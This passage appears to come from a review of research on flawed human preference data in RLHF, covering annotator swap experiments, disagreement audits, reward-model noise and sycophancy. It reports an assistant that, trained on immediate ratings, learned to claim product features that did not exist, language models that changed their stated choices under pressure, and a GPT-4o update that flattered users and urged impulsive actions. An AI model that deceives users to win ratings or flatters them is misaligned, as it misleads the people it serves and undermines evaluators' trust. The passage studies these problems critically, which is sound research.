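In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. The method comes from a psychology experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, were told they had selected it, and were asked why. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

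The reported 95% interval for missed swaps is 86% to 94%. It treats the swaps as independent, but all 18 objections came from 11 people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants made the choice with both answers in view and then saw only one, without its label. They might have forgotten the wording, suspected a glitch or decided not to complain. The reasons they wrote suggest that some of the first judgment survived:

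| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| A reason too vague to assign to either | 35.5% |

Nine people who had not objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. Language models sorted the written reasons into categories, with some manual checking, so the boundaries between the categories are approximate.

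A researcher could test whether a choice was arbitrary by asking the same question again later, without a swap, which Wu lists as future work. The 91% is also not an error rate for labels, because annotation platforms record the original click and have no reason to reverse it. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, a result more relevant to label quality. Either careless choices or differences in taste could explain it.

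Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models that developers might use instead of annotators, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. After a model picked an answer, the next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other one and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

The models could still see their earlier reasoning, which made the check easy. When Wu limited their initial answers to a choice without reasoning, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure had a larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Most of these models are older or smaller, so current ones may behave differently.

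### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He flipped the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. His main measure was the reward margin, the average score gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, required flipping 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked in the same order as the label, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels flipped, it did no better than chance.

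The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, and someone flips 18.75% of the labels at random. The recorded win rate falls to 75%, which halves the score gap from 2.20 to 1.10. But A still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change. A uniformly smaller margin would do little harm, because a developer could compensate with a smaller τ.

But flipping labels also changed how the smaller model ranked some answers. It reversed the clean model's ranking on 11% of test pairs with 10% of labels flipped, and on 20% with 30% flipped. Some of these reversals are probably ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, so the model relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

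Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the chosen answers with the clean reward model. Choosing with the clean model itself raised this score by 0.335, while choosing with the model trained on 50% flipped labels barely raised it. Yet that model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

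Errors concentrated in close calls did much more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the margin almost disappeared, but it stayed mostly intact when he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu argues that real annotation errors would concentrate in close calls because people are least sure of those choices. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from the language models, which accepted false claims more readily when their preference was weak. He didn't measure the strength of the human participants' preferences.

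### Judging after seeing the consequences

Annotators usually rate advice before they know how it turns out, so an assistant can get a good rating by raising false hopes, much as Lang and colleagues' assistant benefited from hiding errors. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the user would do next and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this before comparing the answers. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about the outcome, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating.

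One experiment tested hindsight ratings on a shopping assistant. The shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which of three products has it. During training, a language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. When the evaluator gave ratings before the outcome, its satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's real benefit fell, and the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the ratings came after the outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

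Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people on Prolific and assigned half to each of the two finished assistants, which they used in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
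|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

The first row is the most important for reward modeling. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the misleading assistant about as highly as the honest one (the difference of 0.05 is well within chance). Those ratings would not have taught a reward model to prefer the honest assistant. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the honest assistant more than a point higher. Better-informed judgments therefore removed most of the error in this task.

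However, people supplied none of the training labels. The study shows that real outcomes improve people's ratings and that simulated outcomes improve training when a language model is the judge. It doesn't show that paid annotators would give better labels after reading a simulated outcome. Removing the incentive to exaggerate also doesn't make the simulation accurate. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a product will break, evaluators will penalise an assistant that correctly recommends that product.

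Hindsight can also lead evaluators to confuse a good decision with a lucky one. An evaluator who sees a sound investment lose money may mark down the advice to make it. This is the difference between partial return and regret. The shopping task mostly avoids the problem, because a product either has the required feature or doesn't. For medical or financial advice, evaluators would probably need to see a range of possible outcomes instead of one.

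### From the laboratory to paid annotation

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment, which lets researchers conclude that a reworded question or a video of a crash changed people's answers. Existing preference data could not show this as directly. Paid annotators are probably also sensitive to wording and to their beliefs about the agent.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. In the delivery game, participants pursued a reward that the researchers had taught them, while annotators apply their own values or a company's guidelines. The researchers also excluded people who seemed inattentive, and a company with looser checks would keep some of them. Professional annotators may also practise the same kind of task for weeks, which could make them more consistent or more tired.

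The experimental setting also differs from professional annotation. Wu points out that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice, and normally don't ask for written reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes going against their own view to teach it a norm. An experiment that doesn't present the task as training would miss this effect.

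Companies that employ annotators could test these effects during ordinary work. They could randomly vary the wording of the question, show outcomes for some of the answers, and repeat a few comparisons weeks later. Repeating comparisons would help separate random error from lasting disagreement. Some public datasets already include several ratings of the same answers.

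## Audits of preference datasets: how often annotators disagree or contradict themselves

Most preference datasets record one person's judgment of each pair of answers, so nobody can count disagreements in them. A few datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair, and a few happen to include the same person judging the same answer more than once. Researchers have used these to estimate how often annotators disagree with each other and with themselves.

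### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. Most requests in both datasets came from real users.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators compared each pair. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two, so the researchers treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

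A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter standard, which requires significant preferences on both sides, the figures are 11% and 15%, so which dataset has more disagreement depends on the standard. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and an audit of that release alone would have found less disagreement.

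These rates don't prove that people want different things. Suppose all four annotators want the same answer, and each independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. At least one will then disagree with the others on 40% of pairs, about the rate in MultiPref. An error rate of 12% is at the bottom of the range found in earlier studies of human comparisons. Researchers need to know why annotators disagree to show that the cause is more than carelessness.

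### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair several causes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
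| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one example of an unclear request, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes what the server does, and the other imitates its command prompt. Two careful annotators can reasonably prefer different answers, and asking them to read more closely wouldn't help them agree.

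Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of it. In MultiPref, 14% of the diverging pairs fall in the error class, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. That class covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators miss and others forgive, so these percentages don't measure how often annotators choose the wrong answer by accident.

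This is good evidence that the disagreements involve recognisable features of the answers, but weaker evidence that they reflect what people value. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. They also didn't label pairs on which annotators agreed, many of which presumably differ in length too. Even if length did decide a choice, the annotator may have chosen a longer answer that they valued less, as members of the swayed crowd do, and the table would still include that choice under length.

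No annotator in either dataset judged the same pair twice, so the audit can't distinguish lasting differences from one-off mistakes. Agreement about the causes was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59 in both datasets, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

The more annotators label a pair, the more likely it is that at least one will disagree. If each annotator has a 12% error rate, two annotators disagree on 21% of pairs, and a group of ten splits on 72%. Wu's volunteers matched the existing label on 56.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, but this figure compares one person with one recorded choice, so it isn't comparable to the 39% for groups of four in MultiPref.

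The measured agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two annotators slightly prefer A, one declares a tie and one slightly prefers B. Only one of the six possible pairs of annotators made the same choice, so agreement is 17%. If we drop the tie, one pair in three agrees. If we count a tie as half an agreement with either side, agreement is 42%. Under the definition in *Diverging Preferences*, these annotators don't diverge, because nobody has a strong preference.

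The rating scale affects how often annotators record ties. In HelpSteer2, an annotator who likes one answer slightly more may still give both a 4, while a MultiPref annotator can record the difference directly. Measures such as kappa correct for chance agreement and can give partial credit for near misses. On a version that penalises large differences most heavily, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 0.39. Both figures are low, but they still depend on the scale and the mix of requests.

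The set of answers people see is a less obvious influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers generated by language models. The researchers selected three of the four so that two expressed contrasting values and one balanced them. One contrast was between traditional and secular values. The other was between "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

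The participants' preferences varied widely within every country. The values in 21 language models' English answers to the requests matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Four answers drawn independently from one model included a traditional answer just 15% of the time on average and a survival answer 30% of the time. If every answer on the screen has the same outlook, people who disagree about that outlook cannot show it by choosing among them. A high agreement rate may therefore result from similar answers even when people's preferences differ.

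To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, which raised the figures to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers. In a test with simulated preferences, they tried to train models towards each of the four values. Training on independently drawn answers barely changed the models, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. A language model made all the choices in this test, so the test shows the effect of the answers but doesn't measure human disagreement.

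The same team used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so Community Alignment is much more useful for studying disagreement. Its raw disagreement rates should be higher than MultiPref's even if the annotators are equally careful and equally diverse, because it has more people per prompt and more varied answers. Its annotators also choose one answer out of four, so two people choosing at random would match only 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two answers.

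### Evidence that some differences last

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They generated versions of existing requests at eleven levels of harm and selected borderline ones, with 64% from the middle three levels. The disagreement they found is therefore not representative of disagreement about ordinary requests.

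Because every annotator rated all 150 requests, the researchers could test whether some of an annotator's ratings help to predict the rest. They gave language models ratings for 100 randomly chosen requests and asked them to predict the annotator's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 25.4 points when it saw the group's average ratings, and by 19.6 points when it saw the annotator's own. GPT-5's results were almost the same. The annotator's own ratings would not have improved the predictions if people differed only because of independent mistakes.

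Some of this improvement may come from differences in how annotators use the scale. If one annotator's ratings are always 15 points above another's, a model can learn that offset even though both rank the requests in the same order. The offset would disappear in a comparison between two answers. The result is strong evidence of lasting differences in ratings, but it doesn't show how many of those differences would change an annotator's choice between two answers.

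Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained about 27%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. A developer who recorded only these traits would miss most of the lasting differences between annotators.

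### The same exchange, scored twice

Some recorded choices may not reflect any preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether judgments reflect real preferences before debating how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same political questions months apart, and many gave what looked like random answers.

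They searched for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. They used a language model to find pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

In 135 of these 136 conflicts, the prompts were identical, but only 65 also had identical answers. Where the answers differed, the annotator may simply have liked one better than another.

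The paper also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%), at the same similarity threshold. That set includes 14,576 conflicts between identical prompts, far more than the 65 where the answers were also identical. Most of the 14,576 presumably involve different answers to the same prompt, which annotators are supposed to score differently. The paper's claim that the median PRISM annotator is inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs is probably based on the same larger set. If so, that percentage is a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves.

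For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only conflicts in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which they sorted into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
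| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages are shares of 44 conflicts and don't apply to annotations in general. The researchers didn't classify repeated items that people answered consistently, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

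The classification also depends on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether someone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and similar small talk, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. They then cite the strong link between content type and category as evidence for the scheme, but this link partly follows from how they defined the categories.

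When an annotator gives inconsistent scores, we also can't tell from the scores alone whether the person had no preference or wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and lose concentration later. The situation may also have changed between the two scores. A greeting that seems fine at the start of a conversation is odd in the middle, and a score can depend on which other answers the person has just seen.

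### Similar requests in different words

No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests. They found seven, which gave 673 pairs of ratings from the 100 annotators. In 240 of these pairs of ratings (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

This figure also overstates how often people contradicted themselves. The researchers decided that only three of the seven pairs had the same meaning. In the other four, they thought one request was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more personal details about schoolchildren. An annotator who rated that request much higher was doing what they expected. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, this happened in 106 cases, or 44% of the 240. (The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but that definition would produce more than 240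 large differences.)

The three pairs with the same meaning provide a better test:

| Subject of both requests | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs of requests, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other request 0. Ratings for the first pair may look consistent only because both requests are so harmless that nearly all ratings are close to zero.

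The other two pairs would affect a reward model differently. For the security requests, individual ratings changed a lot but the averages barely did, so the changes would cancel out with enough annotators. For the reactor requests, the average moved by 15 points, and more annotators would not remove that gap. Either the wording swayed people, or they saw a real difference between the requests. The second explanation is possible because one request states more openly that the operator should ignore alarms.

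On the four pairs with different meanings, annotators rated the request the researchers considered milder more than 15 points higher than the other in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these cases as signs of non-attitudes, but acknowledge that some of these annotators may have unusual values.

The 16.7% comes from only three pairs of equivalent requests, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to rewording in general. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which of the others were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points after a small change in wording.

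The researchers chose the 15-point threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's ratings of similar items. If those differences followed a normal distribution around zero, 32% of them would be larger than one standard deviation however consistent the annotators were, so a rate of about a third is not alarming in itself.

The size of the largest differences is more informative. When the rate was recalculated on a wider set of 3,000 pairs of ratings from PluriHarms, with a separate threshold for each annotator, 31.0% of differences exceeded one standard deviation and 14.7% exceeded two. A normal distribution would put fewer than 5% beyond two, so large differences are more common than ordinary wavering would produce. Some may be justified, because many requests in the wider set were only loosely similar.

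### Do consistent annotators judge more harshly?

Random inconsistency would do limited damage if it cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by type of harm. For each annotator and type, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the type}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

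A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests of the same type similarly. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the others. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

This ratio compares ratings of different requests, so it doesn't measure whether people give the same request the same rating twice. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. An annotator who separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 90, even though separating them isn't inconsistent.

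The upper limit of the scale can also make harsh annotators look consistent. Suppose a lenient annotator rates three serious requests 50, 70 and 90, and three mild ones 10, 30 and 50. A harsh annotator judges every request 30 points more severely, but the scale stops at 100, so the serious requests get 80, 100 and 100. Neither annotator makes any errors, but for the serious requests the lenient annotator's ratio is 0.50 and the harsh annotator's is 0.24.

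Dividing by the annotator's own variance doesn't fix this, but it reverses the effect for the mild requests, where the harsh annotator's ratio is 0.73. Whether the ceiling explains the correlation therefore depends on how many types of harm consist mostly of severe requests. Researchers could check by repeating the analysis without ratings close to 0 or 100. Until someone does, the claim that inconsistency makes people lenient remains doubtful.

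The paper's most prominent result is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. To simulate this, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

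These are 11.3% and 7.3% of the 150 requests, or 18.7% together. The headline figure seems to combine two separate changes, and removing the less consistent half alone changes about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes may come from using a smaller pool of annotators. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many, but the paper doesn't give one.

Screening out unreliable annotators would probably not reduce inconsistency much. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. In a model of the ratio, the type of harm accounted for about half of the unexplained variance, and the individual annotator for only about 11%. If the ratio does measure inconsistency, that inconsistency depends more on the type of harm than on the annotator.

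### Would a better noise model be enough?

One objection to this programme is that statisticians already have ways to handle unreliable judgments. A reward model could include a separate β for each annotator, or account for some requests being harder to judge than others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but make two replies.

They argue that a single noise parameter lumps together cases that need different treatment. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, they may have a weak but real preference, which is reasonable to train on. They may also be responding to the wording or the order of the answers, which a model shouldn't learn. Or they may have no preference, in which case it is best to discard the judgment. This is another instance of the identifiability problem, which a better noise model doesn't remove.

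They also reply that the inconsistency biases harm ratings toward leniency, and that standard noise models handle errors in one direction badly. This objection is serious if the bias is real, but it relies on the doubtful correlation between leniency and the inconsistency ratio.

The dispute may be more about data than about models. If developers varied the wording and repeated questions, as suggested earlier, a richer model could estimate how much each factor matters. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add only $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their earlier answer.

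Repeating a question to one annotator doesn't show whether other annotators interpret it the same way. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can answer consistently, and the developer will mistake their difference in interpretation for a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators to find such cases. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent judgments produces a better reward model.

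### Fatigue, distress and preference cycles

An annotator's judgment may also change over a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that sustained distress leads annotators to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The evidence comes mainly from content moderators, many of whom have viewed large amounts of violent material with little support. Some preference work involves similar material, but direct evidence about its annotators is limited, and the paper doesn't measure any effect on their choices.

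The paper's arithmetic shows why the question is worth testing. If 20% of judgments come from distressed annotators, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall win rate of comforting answers rises by 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce this increase.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. These values are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

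Companies could test the hypothesis with their own records by checking whether annotators' preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing requests. They would have to account for changes in topic, instructions and the models that produced the answers. By contrast, if ordinary tiredness only makes people careless, their repeated judgments should agree less often late in a session, without shifting towards any particular kind of answer.

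Preference cycles are even harder to find in existing data. A cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent this, so frequent cycles would be a serious problem for any reward model that outputs one number. To detect a cycle, researchers need the same person to compare all three pairs separately.

None of the datasets above can be used to check whether one person's preferences form a cycle. MultiPref has only two answers per request, and a cycle needs at least three. In HelpSteer2 and PRISM, people give each answer a number, and numbers can't form a cycle. In Community Alignment, people pick the best of four answers, which doesn't show how they would rank the other three. When many people rate the same answers, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do.

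Carelessness also produces cycles. Someone with a clear ranking of three answers who makes an independent error in 12% of comparisons produces a cycle 11% of the time, and someone who clicks at random produces one 25% of the time. An audit would therefore have to repeat the comparisons to show that a cycle persists.

### How common each problem is

The rates below are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ in their tasks, scales and numbers of annotators.

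| Problem | Dataset | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree about which answer is better | MultiPref | Opposing preferences among four annotators, at least one significant | 39% of pairs |
| People disagree about which answer is better | HelpSteer2 | Same measure, three to five annotators | 24% of pairs |
| People strongly disagree | MultiPref, HelpSteer2 | Significant preferences on both sides | 11%, 15% of pairs |
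| People disagree about deliberately varied answers | Community Alignment | At least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts | No rate found |
| One person scores similar exchanges differently | PRISM | Scores at least 15 points apart | 19.9% of 683 pairs, including many with different answers |
| One person scores an identical answer differently | PRISM | Scores at least 15 points apart | 44 conflicts; total number of repeats not given |
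| One person rates equivalent requests differently | PluriHarms | Ratings more than 30 points apart | 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings |
| One person rates the milder request as more harmful | PluriHarms | More than 15 points in the unexpected direction | 7.9% of 392 pairs of ratings |
| The majority's verdict depends on which annotators count | PluriHarms | Verdict changes when only the more consistent half votes | 11.3% of 150 requests (headline figure: 18.6%) |
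| One person reverses a choice between the same two answers | None of those above | Same comparison repeated later | Not measured |
| Fatigue or distress changes choices | None of those above | Drift within a session or after disturbing material | Not measured |
| One person has a lasting preference cycle | None of those above | All three pairs compared, then repeated | Not measured |

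## Evidence from trained reward models and deployed assistants

An error in preference data does harm only if the reward model learns it and the assistant then acts on it. Researchers have traced sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when that belief is false, through most of these steps. For example, if a user asks whether unused muscle turns into fat and says they think it does, a sycophantic assistant tells them they are right.

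### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this worse. They take a request that contains a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let $M_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\tau)$, the factor from the ideal RLHF solution, over the agreeing answers and $M_0$ its average over the corrections, with each answer weighted by how often the assistant gives it before training. If the assistant agreed with probability $p$ before training, it now agrees with probability

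$$\frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1+(1-p)\,M_0}.$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when $M_1 > M_0$. Suppose the assistant starts by agreeing 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. Training raises agreement to 29% at $\tau = 1$ and to 97% at $\tau = 0.1$. An assistant that never agreed with the false belief before training would still never agree with it afterward.

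When training is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher mean score. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. At $\tau = 1$, agreement rises from 20% to 26%. At $\tau = 0.5$, where training is stronger, it falls to 8% because the few corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. Best-of-N sampling works in a similar way, since a larger N gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

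### From biased comparisons to biased scores

The scores come from comparisons, but only those between an agreeing answer and a correction are direct evidence of which group scores higher. For each of these pairs, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the gap between the two groups' mean scores (Theorem 4). A positive average therefore means that weak training will increase sycophancy.

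Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean score. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers win 60% of these comparisons, and the other 5% are so bad that they win one in 10,000. Agreeing answers then win 57% of the comparisons overall, but their mean score is 0.08 lower than that of corrections.

Theorem 4 also shows that sycophancy can arise even when the choice model predicts well. The formula can reproduce every win rate exactly and still count the appeal of agreement as value, as it does with the swayed crowd. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels better to read or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent annotators do, but Shapira and colleagues haven't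 tested this conjecture.

When annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average log-odds and the fitted scores can point in opposite directions. The counterexample has two agreeing answers, A1 and A2, and two corrections, C1 and C2:

| Mixed pair | Share of mixed pairs | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and C1 | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| A1 and C2 | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 |
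| A2 and C1 | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| A2 and C2 | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 |

The average log-odds are +0.316, entirely because of the last pair. But the fitted scores put the agreeing answers 0.066 below the corrections on average, so weak training would reduce sycophancy. This is because the fit matches the overall win rate on mixed pairs, which is 48%. A 98% win rate has very large log-odds but adds only a limited amount to an average of win rates.

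Swapping the labels gives the more worrying case, where the average log-odds favour correction but the fitted scores favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that positive average log-odds still guarantee a positive score gap if the average is large enough compared with the fit's errors. If win rates stay between 10% and 90% and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by 5 percentage points on average, the guarantee holds when the average log-odds exceed 0.56, roughly the log-odds of a 64% win rate.

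### How often public reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models meet the condition, using three public models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The test used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. For each reward model, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

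They then sampled N answers from a different assistant and used the reward model to pick the best one. A larger N produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. The second result shows that optimisation doesn't increase sycophancy by itself, because the effect depends on which answers the reward model scores higher.

This is good evidence that scores and behaviour are linked, but weaker evidence that human bias caused the scores, because the researchers didn't examine the comparisons used to train these reward models. They also didn't control for possible differences in tone or length between the two sets of answers, so some of the gap could be a preference for an encouraging style. At least one question, about a favourite colour, has no false belief to correct.

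The researchers also found that an assistant was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. They compared existing models and didn't vary the reward, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops amplification is $\tau\ln(M_1/M_0)$, or 0.5 in the first example. The paper doesn't test this remedy, but it cites an earlier experiment in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false, and the comparisons don't provide a way to do either.

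### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on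 short-term feedback.

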